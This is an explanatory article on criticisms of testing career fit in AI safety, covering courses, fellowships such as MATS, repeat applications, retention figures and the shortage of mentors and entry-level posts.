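# Critiques of cheap fit-testing in AI safety careers: endless exploration and upskilling traps

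## The case for testing fit cheaply before committing

People who want to work on AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, are usually advised to test their fit through small steps, such as a course, a short project or a fellowship, before committing. Critics think people can repeat these steps indefinitely, and that the steps bring newcomers into a field with too few senior people to supervise them.

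A fellowship here means a fixed-term programme, usually lasting a few months, that gives participants a mentor, a project and often a stipend. The AI safety field is young. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, puts the full-time workforce at a few dozen people in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. Some run experiments on AI models, some do policy research, and others are generalists who work on operations, programme management, communication or field-building (recruiting and training other people). No single degree or licence leads into all these jobs, and a newcomer may have to choose between jobs they have never seen anyone do.

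### Personal fit

Personal fit is how well a person can expect to perform in a kind of work compared with others who do it. The 80,000 Hours career guide chapter *How to find the right career for you* adds the condition "if you work at it", so fit means expected performance after practice, which can differ a lot from present skill.

80,000 Hours estimates a person's expected impact in a role by multiplying the average impact of people in that role by the person's fit, meaning their performance relative to the average. Suppose someone would be half as productive as the average researcher but twice as productive as the average programme manager. They should choose research only if the average researcher does more than four times as much good as the average programme manager. Good fit also builds career capital (the skills, connections, credentials and savings that make later work more effective),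 because people who do well at one thing get offers to do others.

The multiplier is only worth measuring if people differ widely, and they seem to. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders across a range of fields in which the top 10% made about half of all contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%, so the average member of the top tenth produced about 17 times as much as the average member of the bottom half. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, gives his opinion, without data, that the gap between a great and a mediocre fit "swamps other differences" in impact between most pairs of jobs in the field. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.)

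Some of the spread is luck, as 80,000 Hours concedes. Two equally skilled researchers can pick equally promising questions, and one question can turn out to be much easier. Testing fit can't predict luck, so the 17-fold gap overstates how much a person could gain by choosing a better job.

### The ladder of tests

A cheap test is any low-cost way to learn about one's fit before a large commitment. 80,000 Hours advises people to rank their options roughly, write down the questions whose answers would most change the ranking, and then go after the answers in order of cost. Its example has six rungs:

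1. Read career profiles and research on the area, and ask a chatbot what the jobs are like (2–5 hours).
2. Talk to someone who works in the area (2 hours).
3. Talk to a friend who can give an outside view (2 hours).
4. Talk to three more people in the area and read one or two books (20 hours).
5. Do a relevant project, such as a side project, volunteering or a round of job applications (1–4 weeks).
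6. Take a work placement, an internship or a graduate course (2–24 months).

The person re-ranks their options after each test, so they take a longer test only when the shorter ones haven't settled the question. The first four tests take 26 to 29 hours in total, less than a working week, while the last can take two years. 80,000 Hours often meets people who apply for a master's degree to try out economics, when they could have started with a textbook.

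Applying for jobs may tell people more about their fit, for the time it takes, than the projects on the list. Employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the job, which most applicants haven't, and an applicant can get their judgment just by applying.

The first four rungs of the ladder take 29 hours, less than 0.04% of a career of about 80,000 hours. The share is larger for someone with short timelines, who expects AI to become transformative soon and so thinks their career has less time in which to matter. If only the next five years count, at 2,000 working hours a year, those four rungs still take just 0.3% of the time. A four-week project takes 1.6%, and a full-time 12-week fellowship takes nearly 5%, which is a much larger commitment.

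Ngo recommends starting with a more substantial test than a conversation, namely work with fast feedback, typically a concrete project "rather than just reading and learning", and seeing how quickly progress comes. Ngo thinks newcomers can do this sooner than they expect, since first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin research in deep learning, though they need to be able to code. The two approaches probably test different things. Someone can learn from a conversation that they would hate the daily routine of a job, but it is a much worse way to find out whether they would be any good at it.

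### How much a test can tell

80,000 Hours argues for testing fit because people predict job performance badly, and worst when they rely on thought alone. Its evidence is a meta-analysis of the methods employers use to choose staff, covering hundreds of studies over a century, with figures from a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues. The figures are correlations, where 0 means that a method gives no information about performance and 1 means that it predicts performance perfectly.

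| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that someone in the top half on the method is in the top half on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience in the field | 0.07 | 52% |

The last column converts the correlation r using ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which holds if scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would give 50%.

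80,000 Hours takes the unstructured interview as the closest thing in the data to going with one's gut, and it does poorly. Work samples, where a candidate does a short graded task that mimics the job, do better. So do structured interviews, where the interviewer asks about traits that the job is known to need. Hence the advice to ask people in the field what drives success and to get as close as possible to doing the work. Years of experience carry almost no information, which is awkward for anyone who would judge a newcomer by time served. (The figure compares people with each other. It doesn't mean that practice fails to improve the person who practises.)

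But the same correlations are too weak to justify relying on any one test. Of the people who score in the bottom half on a work sample, 39% would still be in the top half of performers, so one weekend on a coding project is weak grounds for giving up if it goes badly, or for quitting a job if it goes well. The correlations also cover only the first couple of years of work, and 80,000 Hours expects longer forecasts to be worse. However, tests may sort complete newcomers better than the table implies, because the studies looked at people who had already applied for the job, and applicants resemble each other more than the general public does.

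The evidence also doesn't quite match the advice. In the studies, an employer designed and graded the work sample, whereas someone who tests their own fit with a side project does both themselves. And a project of a few weeks, often on a question that a mentor picked, reveals almost nothing about research taste, the ability to choose promising research questions and scope them without constant guidance.

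Averaging several tests predicts performance better than relying on one, and 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five opinions when asking experts about one's chances. If their errors were independent, four tests that each correlate at 0.33 with performance would together correlate at about 0.57, and the 61% in the table would become 69%. The actual gain is smaller because the errors overlap. For example, someone who freezes in one timed coding test will probably freeze in the next. Even so, this gain is the best argument for a ladder of tests over a single trial. Since another test nearly always adds a little information, the advice also needs a rule for when to stop.

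### The usual route into AI safety

In AI safety, the ladder has become a sequence of programmes that tends to start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety and biosecurity, runs a free online course called *AGI Strategy* that takes 25 hours over either five days or five weeks. In each of its five units, participants read and write for three hours, then discuss the material with about eight others for two. BlueDot also runs *Frontier AI Governance*, a course of around 40 hours on how governments and institutions might steer AI, and invites people who want to "test [their] interest" to take it.

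The next step is either a bootcamp or a part-time project. A bootcamp is upskilling, which means time spent mainly learning skills for later work rather than doing that work. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs for four to five weeks in London, most recently from 5 October to 6 November 2026 with about 30 places. Participants build and train a small language model, study reinforcement learning, learn to evaluate models and finish with a one-week research project. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend. Applicants must code well in Python and pass a coding assessment and an interview, so they learn something about their fit before the program starts.

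SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people with mentors for three-month remote projects and doesn't require research experience. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. At 5 to 20 hours a week, a project takes 65 to 260 hours over 13 weeks, and the upper end is more than a month of full-time work. For someone with a job, it may still be cheaper than a full-time test, because they can keep the job.

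The last step is a late-stage fellowship, which is meant to lead directly to a job. The next round of MATS runs for 12 weeks from January 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London, and pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows can apply to extend by 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply are accepted. An extended fellowship lasts roughly 9 to 15 months, which is well into the top rung of the ladder. MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Not everyone goes straight into a job, and some people do several fellowships in a row. The route also depends on the field's absorption capacity, meaning how many newcomers organisations can hire and supervise well in a given period. Ngo already described alignment research as "mentorship-constrained" in 2023.

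One research engineer who switched into the field advises newcomers to choose a fellowship over a degree if they can get one, because fellowships focus on the skills the work needs, while degrees take a long time and include irrelevant lectures. The engineer grants that a degree still counts for the most competitive posts and that a student loan can support someone while they study on the side. The difference in length is a strong argument for fellowships, since a two-year master's lasts as long as eight MATS fellowships. Ngo cares more about the mentor than the institution. Most of the best research mentors were not yet working on alignment when Ngo wrote, so a professor's lab could be the right place to learn if the professor would welcome a relevant topic. Someone with short timelines doesn't think they have years to spend on a PhD with the wrong supervisor.

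### What BlueDot's numbers can support

The most striking evidence for wide, low-commitment entry is the reach of BlueDot's courses. 80,000 Hours reports that they have reached more than 7,000 people, and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. That is about one in seven, from an organisation that had seven staff at the time. BlueDot Impact's *About us* now puts the number reached at over 10,000. BlueDot Impact also advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but that figure covers only graduates, and the roles need not be in AI safety.

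None of this shows that the courses caused the careers, and 80,000 Hours doesn't claim that they caused all of them. It assumes that a course made each of the nearly 1,000 people around 10% more likely to join the field, and concludes that BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Assuming 1% instead would give about 10 careers, and 50% would give about 500. 80,000 Hours adds that a proper estimate would have to account for alumni who later leave the field and those who have yet to enter it.

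People who sign up for a course on AI safety are already unusually likely to end up working on it. BlueDot Impact estimates that only a few thousand people work in the field, so its alumni make up a large share of them. We would see the same thing if most people entering the field took the same free course, even if it changed nothing for them.

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course gives some idea of how large this effect is. Of the 342 people it admitted, 18 already worked on AI safety, and by early 2024, 123 did. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. BlueDot's staff credited the course with bringing in the other 20 and with speeding up the 85. Even 20 is a good return on a course that cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in all, which works out to about £7,500 for each additional person in the field. This evidence is limited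 because the staff were judging their own course and had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't taken it.

A survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked people in the field more directly what had influenced them. According to 80,000 Hours, over 60% of the several hundred respondents named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in how they chose their path. However, the survey included only people who had stayed in the field.

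All these figures measure recruitment, but a test of fit is also meant to show people when the work doesn't suit them. It may have done that for some of the six in seven who don't hold AI safety roles, who could have taken a course, found out in 25 hours that the work wasn't for them and gone back to something they do well.

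## The argument that courses, fellowships and applications become a loop

Some people who finish a course neither find a job in AI safety nor return to their old work. Instead, they apply to one programme after another. Critics argue that the series of tests becomes a loop for these people, because no test ever shows them whether to carry on.

### How someone gets stuck

Suppose a software engineer finishes a three-month SPAR project without a job offer. Applying for jobs is slow. In 2026, interviewers spoke with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety. One had gone through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. But most people finish the first MATS application form in one to two hours, according to MATS (2026), so the engineer applies for fellowships instead.

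Most of those applications will fail. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and MATS made roughly 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. People who are rejected seldom learn why, and the advice they get often directs them to other programmes. MATS suggests that applicants strengthen their profiles through research programmes such as SPAR and PIBBSS or bootcamps such as ARENA and ML4Good, though it also mentions degrees and independent research. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) asks every organisation to send a letter that helps "redirect and upskill rejected applicants". Such a letter is kinder than silence, but it also keeps people in the cycle of training and applying. If the engineer does win a place, the fellowship ends after a few months and they have to start applying again.

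Each step makes sense on its own. Another programme brings skills, a mentor who can write a reference, and a name that employers recognise. But with every round the engineer spends more effort on passing selection, which isn't the same as getting better at the work. MATS recommends practising coding challenges, for example, because some applicants take a timed coding test called CodeSignal. An analysis of fellow selection by MATS (2026) found that CodeSignal scores predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows. (Mentors rate only the people who got in. If most of those scored well, the correlation would be weak even for a useful test.)

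Some critics of the loop think newcomers keep exploring and never decide. Others think newcomers collect credentials when they could be doing useful work, or that the field keeps people in short, insecure posts. These problems can occur separately. For example, a researcher on a third short grant may have chosen the field years ago and be doing excellent work, but still not know how they will support themselves when the grant ends.

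### Exploring without deciding

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the largest dataset on repeat fellowships, drawn from 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine late-stage fellowships. The table gives the total and the five largest programmes.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
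| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |

Clay finds it surprising that more than 10% did another fellowship afterwards, since all nine fellowships are supposed to lead directly to a job. However, nearly four in five people did only one. Only 13 people, around 2% of the sample, had done other fellowships both before and after, making at least three in total. Someone who replied to Clay sees no problem even with doing two. If a fellowship is a way to fund and mentor a career change, they argue, some people will need three months and others six. That seems right for the people in this dataset.

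The contrast between ERA and MATS also looks more like fellows progressing between programmes than getting stuck in a loop. ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Clay counted 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI and 6 between ERA and MATS. Only 8 ERA fellows had done a fellowship before, so most of those moves were probably from ERA to the other two. Clay suggests that ERA may be a feeder for other programmes, even though it is about as competitive as most of them.

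The low MATS figure needs a caveat because about 75% of MATS fellows stay on for the extension, which doesn't count as another fellowship. Fifteen months at MATS therefore counts as one fellowship, while three months at ERA and three at GovAI count as two.

The sample probably misses some repeats. Clay estimates that it covers at most about half of all alumni, those who list the fellowship on LinkedIn. People are less likely to list junior programmes than prestigious ones. The sample also includes current participants, who haven't had time to do anything afterwards.

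A more serious gap is that everyone in the dataset got into a selective fellowship. This leaves out people who apply for a year and never get in, who would be the clearest victims of the loop. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised* (2025), Clay describes once spending six months applying to "fellowship after fellowship without success". *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes about seven months that its author spent mainly on applications.

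MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants to the summer 2026 cohort had applied before. Mentors put 15.2% of these returning applicants on their ranked lists of candidates, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, so reapplying isn't obviously a mistake. But people who came close the first time are probably more likely to reapply, so the gap doesn't show that an extra year of preparation improves anyone's chances.

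A rejection at these odds is also very weak evidence about fit. Suppose 20% of applicants would make good researchers, and a good one is four times as likely as the others to get an offer. If 5.5% of applicants get offers, one rejection lowers the chance that an applicant is in the good group from 20% to about 18%. Three independent rejections lower it to 15%. Someone who relies on rejections to decide when to stop could keep applying for years. More feedback would help, and seven of the people interviewed in 2026 named it as one of the field's biggest opportunities for improvement. But selectors don't know very much themselves. In three earlier MATS cohorts, applicants' submissions explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

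### Collecting credentials

The 2026 interviews are the most direct evidence that programme names work as credentials. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test candidates' values but actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which signals mattered. The candidates averaged 15 years of professional experience. Thirteen people called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships and conferences.

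Most of the candidates found the interviewers through an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so the sample probably over-represents people with frustrating job searches. The interviewers also didn't separate candidates who had found jobs from those still looking.

Employers have a reason to use quick filters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and reading them at five minutes each would take 56 hours. Some applicants now send AI-written CVs and can't discuss the experience listed on them. Having completed a known programme at least shows that someone else has checked the applicant. But this filter can miss good people. In one organisation's work trials, candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

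The time applicants spend adds up. In the interviewers' example, 500 people apply for a job with a four-hour application. Together they spend 2,000 hours, about as long as the successful applicant will work in a year. If 90% of them make little effort, the serious ones still spend 200 hours. Each person spends less time than the group, but spends it again with every application. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) logs the time one applicant spent on each application, including three hours on one for a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI that had not led to an interview.

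It is less clear that collecting programmes works. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether summer 2026 applicants with more kinds of AI safety experience did better. When an applicant whom mentors ranked was compared with one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant had more kinds of experience 52.5% of the time (counting ties as half), against 50% expected by chance. The analysis counted categories, such as "research program" or "structured course", so an applicant with four fellowships could look the same as one with a single fellowship. It therefore can't show whether a prestigious name helps.

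A different question on the same form predicted selection better. Applicants ranked AI risks, and MATS scored how closely their order matched a reference order. Mentors later ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. This could mean that people who understand the risks make better fellows, or that knowing how the community thinks helps people get in, as the experienced candidates complained.

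MATS alumni value the credential nearly as much as the training. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with increasing their research or technical skill, and 30 with strengthening their CV. The counts were this close even though the 123 respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, a sample that favours the programme.

Much of the AI safety field grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the movement does a "terrible job" of telling people how hard it is to get a job in AI safety, and that newcomers rely too much on its courses and guides. The contributor wants fellowships to publish their odds, such as 10 places for 300 applicants, and field-builders to give more credit for an internship and a paper than for reading a book and attending a hackathon.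 One person replied that people who apply for jobs outside the movement also compete against candidates with a much wider range of experience.

Another commenter is less worried, expecting hiring to get easier quickly and arguing that time spent on technical upskilling isn't wasted because industry wants the same skills. The commenter concedes that this is less true of policy, strategy and field-building, and that career guides tend to suit people who can afford months without work. A third commenter expects organisations to grow slowly and painfully whatever their funding. In 2026 this third forecast looked more accurate, because employers were getting hundreds of applications per post and still leaving posts open for months.

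The point about transferable skills is a good one, but for someone who already has a technical job, the right comparison is with the skills they would have gained by staying in it. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one former machine learning engineer thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. A student with no such job could gain a great deal from the same months.

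### Short posts and the comparison with postdocs

Another forum commenter compares working in AI safety to being a postdoc, a researcher on a temporary contract after a PhD. The commenter was replying to a claim that AI safety workers, unlike young academics, don't face job insecurity or an oversupply of candidates. The comparison is more about how often people have to reapply than about pay, since some fellowships pay well. Postdocs usually have funding for a year or more, while many newcomers to AI safety have it for a few months.

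The commenter compares the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places expected in 2026 with the roughly 1,100 full-time staff at self-described AI safety organisations in 2025. This comparison overstates the amount of temporary work. If every place were full-time for 12 weeks, 2,500 places would add up to about 580 years of full-time work, or roughly half the staff count. Many places are part-time, and the staff count probably leaves out a few thousand people. Long extensions raise the fellowship total, so temporary work is still a large part of the field, but not necessarily most of it.

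The bleakest figure in the comparison comes from a MATS retrospective, which found that 17% of respondents were unemployed five months after a four-month extension that ended in July 2024. Of the 36 scholars in the cohort, 18 responded. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three had no paid work or study. Even if the respondents were typical, the true unemployment rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 39%. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety jobs, and also to weak back-up plans and gaps in skills and experience.

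The same retrospective has better evidence of a loop. Most scholars aimed to work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, but MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join one and then did. In a survey of 16 scholars near the end of the extension, a few wondered whether joining MATS again was their "best, realistic option".

Conditions at MATS have improved since then. In 2024, scholars generally needed an outside grant to take part in the extension. By autumn 2026, MATS was funding extensions itself, at $7,680 a month. A fellow who gets a full year's extension has about as much security as a postdoc on a short contract, but still has to look for a permanent job at the end.

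### Do four in five really stay?

Defenders of fellowships can point out that about 80% of alumni reportedly stay in AI safety. If so, most people who get into a late-stage fellowship find a way to keep working in the field.

MATS gave the 80% figure in January 2026 without defining what counted, and has since lowered it to 75%. The 2024 alumni survey found a similar total of 78%, made up of 49% who were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. So more than a third of the people who had "stayed" had no employer in the field, and the rest included interns. Only 46% of alumni answered, so the true share among all alumni could be anywhere between 36% and 90%, depending on what the others were doing.

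Clay also estimated about 80% for the nine fellowships, but did so by "eyeballing it" without a formal definition, and calls the result directional. Clay notes that it agrees with the MATS figure. However, the two figures aren't independent, because MATS fellows make up a third of Clay's sample.

The commenter who made the postdoc comparison concludes that retention mostly means moving between temporary positions. The data don't show this, because none of these figures separates permanent jobs from temporary ones. But some alumni clearly do live this way. One of the MATS alumni in the 2024 survey was working on a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for newcomers, and had just finished an introductory fellowship, which is a step back from MATS. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs "for years" and found short-term grants too stressful. A third person, commenting elsewhere,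 left a job to do AI Safety Camp, took an introductory course alongside it, went through MATS and its extension, and then did independent research for about a year, with eight and a half months of funding left. Any retention figure would count that person as a success, but their path could also be an example of the loop.

Retention also doesn't show what people would have done without the programme. AI Safety Camp is one of the few programmes with estimates of both retention and its effect on careers. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, 17 of 24 survey respondents (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. But Arb estimated that only 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp, after tracking 101 participants and finding 8 who had plausibly changed direction after attending. Late-stage fellowships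 are longer and give more support, so they may change more careers than the camp did. But they also pick people who are already further along, many of whom would have entered the field anyway.

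## The argument that the field trains more juniors than it can supervise

The loop would be less of a problem if it led to enough jobs. Some critics argue that it can't, however good the applicants are, because the field has too few experienced people to supervise newcomers. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well. Once an organisation's senior staff have no time to spare, it hires only people who need little supervision, and most people who have just finished a fellowship still need a lot. They apply to another programme instead, where they take up more of the mentors' time.

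Around 2023, a machine learning researcher made this argument in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. The commenter said that the big labs could hire only a few people a year. More organisations would mean more jobs, but starting one required an experienced researcher with their own agenda. Everyone else ended up doing independent research on a grant, and the commenter doubted that people would become senior researchers without working alongside one.

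Someone replied that the shortage of mentors should ease as juniors gain experience, and expected the best of them to be ready to lead teams after a year or two of research. How fast it eases depends on how many juniors become able to mentor. Suppose a mentor supervises six fellows a year. If one in six can mentor others two years later, each year of mentoring adds one mentor, but if only one in sixty can, adding one takes ten years of mentoring.

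### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They came from labs, think tanks, nonprofits, companies, funders and government bodies, but most interviews were about technical work, so the findings on governance rest on less evidence. MATS published its overall impressions with almost no counts, so it is hard to tell how many of the 23 shared a given view.

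The employers described the same shortage as the LessWrong commenter. Even an organisation with money to hire can overload its supervisors if it grows too fast, so many want people who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. They feel they must avoid a bad hire, so they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague whose judgment they trust, and less on credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references hardly help, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

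Some employers had hiring problems that more mentors would do little to solve. A few large organisations had enough senior staff to supervise more people but couldn't get approval to hire them. Frontier labs mostly draw on their own engineering teams to fill jobs building safety measures into products, because people can't learn that work outside the labs.

Employers also expected to want fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more coding and routine experiments. In their experience, senior engineers got more out of coding agents because they noticed bad designs, while juniors often accepted whatever the agent wrote. MATS calls researchers who quickly run experiments within an existing agenda "iterators", and those who create new agendas "connectors". In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues found that safety teams at the largest labs mainly wanted iterators.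 Employers still preferred iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years.

A January 2026 podcast, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, also links the change to coding agents, but its reason is that they make it easier to do AI research without strong engineering skills. Both effects can happen together. If an agent can write the code, coding skill no longer sets a candidate apart, and employers look for judgment about which experiment to run. Agents have improved a lot since the interviews, so this may happen sooner than employers expected. However, better agents also make fewer mistakes that only a senior engineer would catch, so supervisors could spend less time correcting code and take on more juniors.

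Job adverts from 2026 suggest that openings for newcomers are already rare. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) found that, of 69 posts open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June, only 6% were clearly open to early-career applicants and 46% had senior titles. It counted a post as open to newcomers only if the title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or the description asked for at most two years' experience. Nearly half the posts fell into neither group, and some of those may take newcomers. But organisations fill many senior posts without advertising them, so the adverts may understate how senior the hiring is.

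*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is more encouraging for newcomers. Several of the 38 leaders surveyed said a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough preparation for someone who was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. They made an exception for technical research, which most fellowships train people to do.

### More fellows than new posts

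Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, puts the number of research fellows in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, of around 2,000 research fellows and 300 others. The supply is still growing. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, and OpenAI scheduled a new safety fellowship to start in September 2026.

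Places are still hard to get. Zurek finds acceptance rates below 3% at many programmes. Pivotal reports about 3% for its own fellowship and 1–5% for similar ones. Applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

These rates understate a person's chance of getting into at least one fellowship, because one person can apply to many. If every programme accepted 3% of applications, filling 2,000 places would take about 67,000 applications. If each person applied to ten programmes, there would be about 6,700 applicants, and about 30% of them would get a place (assuming nobody took two).

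The bigger problem may come after the fellowship. The figure of 1,100 full-time staff comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates yearly growth at 21% for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else. The table assumes yearly growth of either 25% or 40% and compares the number of new posts with 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows.

| Posts now | Assumed yearly growth | New posts in a year | Research fellows per new post |
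|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 25% | 275 | 7–9 |
| 1,100 | 40% | 440 | 5–6 |
| 3,000 | 25% | 750 | about 3 |
| 3,000 | 40% | 1,200 | about 2 |

The larger starting figure allows for people missing from the count. McAleese agreed with commenters that these include many academics who do the same work without using the label. Growth may also be faster than 25%. McAleese's model assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, which overstates past staffing and so understates growth. McAleese estimated 400 people in 2022, and reaching 1,100 three years later takes growth of 40% a year. However, some of that increase comes from the 2025 count including organisations that the earlier one missed.

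The last column doesn't show a fellow's odds of getting a job, because some people take two fellowships in a year, some places are part-time, and some fellows are students who will return to their degrees. People leaving the field would also free up posts: if a tenth of the people in 1,100 posts left each year, there would be another 110 openings. But fellows also compete with people who never did a fellowship, and many new posts are for managers or operations staff.

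Even the most generous row, with 1,200 new posts, is hard to reconcile with the claim that about 80% of fellows stay in AI safety. If 80% of all 2,000 to 2,500 fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people a year, at least a third more than the number of new posts. Grants and further programmes probably explain part of the gap. Retention across all fellowships may also be lower than 80%, since Zurek sees reasons to expect less of short or remote ones.

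### How a post can draw hundreds of applicants and stay empty

Hiring is hard even though there are several fellows for every new post. According to 80,000 Hours, only a small fraction of applicants have what employers want, and those people tend to get several offers. If the best candidate goes elsewhere, the next one is often much weaker. The shortage of supervisors gives employers another reason to leave a post empty, because a weak hire takes up a senior colleague's time.

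Repeat applications inflate the numbers further. Suppose 100 strong candidates each send 3 applications before finding a job, while 400 weaker ones each send 15. The weaker candidates are 80% of the people but send 95% of the applications. Repeat applications can't explain everything, since fellowship mentors have publicly said how well qualified their applicants are.

Many newcomers also train for jobs that are already crowded. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship. At the same time, it was hiring someone to help run the fellowship and heard from only a few qualified people.

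Clay argued in August 2025 that the field's programmes cause this mismatch. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships, Clay knew of only three for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. People who would make excellent organisers or advocates therefore have to compete as researchers first. Clay suggested that someone better than 94% of people at research would probably not get a research fellowship, but might be better than 99% at government or advocacy work.

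Kairos and Constellation see the same gap in hiring. In their experience, research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract hundreds of applications but at most five from people who meet the core requirements. Even programmes meant for field-builders lose people to research. 80,000 Hours reports that most participants in the Pathfinder Fellowship, which Kairos runs for organisers of university AI safety groups, have gone on to research roles.

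One experienced hiring manager disagreed with part of Clay's argument. For a senior management job, they would choose a researcher who had done MATS over a manager with an MBA, because they could teach the researcher to manage people but couldn't teach the manager enough technical background to set priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed with the hiring manager. They had once taught maths to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out. Their argument is a good reason to train research managers as researchers first, but it doesn't apply to someone who organises conferences or recruits staff.

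The shortage of generalists is also mostly limited to certain jobs. Zurek explains that organisations can usually hire for finance or legal work from outside the field, but for managing programmes or recruiting researchers they want people who already know AI safety. For senior operations jobs they want both experience and commitment to the cause, and mostly find people with only one. A newcomer with general skills may fit none of these jobs. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), one such person describes treating their paid work as a side project for six months while trying to enter the field. People at a conference assured this person that the field needed their skills, but the newcomer still had no contract.

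Employers could also look outside AI safety for experienced field-builders. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of such people outside the AI safety community, apart from effective altruism organisers. A reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have been building fields for decades and employ tens of thousands of people to do it. Zurek replied that these people exist but have no shared community or job title that employers could use to find them.

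Most people who write about these shortages run, fund or attend the programmes meant to fix them. MATS appealed for donations in the same post as its interviews, and Kairos and Constellation were recruiting for a new residency for generalists. Zurek was a field-building fellow with four months in AI safety, and warns that the review relies heavily on MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd. They all have an interest in finding gaps that another programme could fill. They have less to gain from saying that the field struggles to absorb the juniors it already trains, which makes that claim more credible.

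### Whether money or mentors are scarce

Commenters on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* disagreed about whether a shortage of mentors is what limits the field. One argued that training people faster wouldn't help, because there were few senior jobs for them to move into and "there isn't enough money" to create more. Others answered that donors had given plenty, and that the field was short of mentors and people who could judge where the money should go.

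Some evidence counts against a simple shortage of mentors. According to Kidd, MATS took every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Plenty of researchers are therefore willing to mentor, but MATS either doesn't rate most of them highly enough or can't support more of them. Zurek also reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Those programmes leave some mentoring capacity unused, and loosening their selection might do more good than adding mentors.

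Money can be plentiful overall and still hard for a newcomer to get. Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They pass over promising projects because they don't have time to assess them. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money, so projects that it can't or won't fund have few alternatives. This narrows the disagreement between the two sides, since a grantmaker who can judge research proposals is also a senior person in short supply.

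One way to create more jobs is to start more organisations. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that many promising research agendas have room for more people, such as AI control, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. An experienced researcher replied that founders have to make hard judgments with nobody to defer to, and that most attempts to start new organisations in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) looked doomed. If so, starting more organisations would require people who are already scarce.

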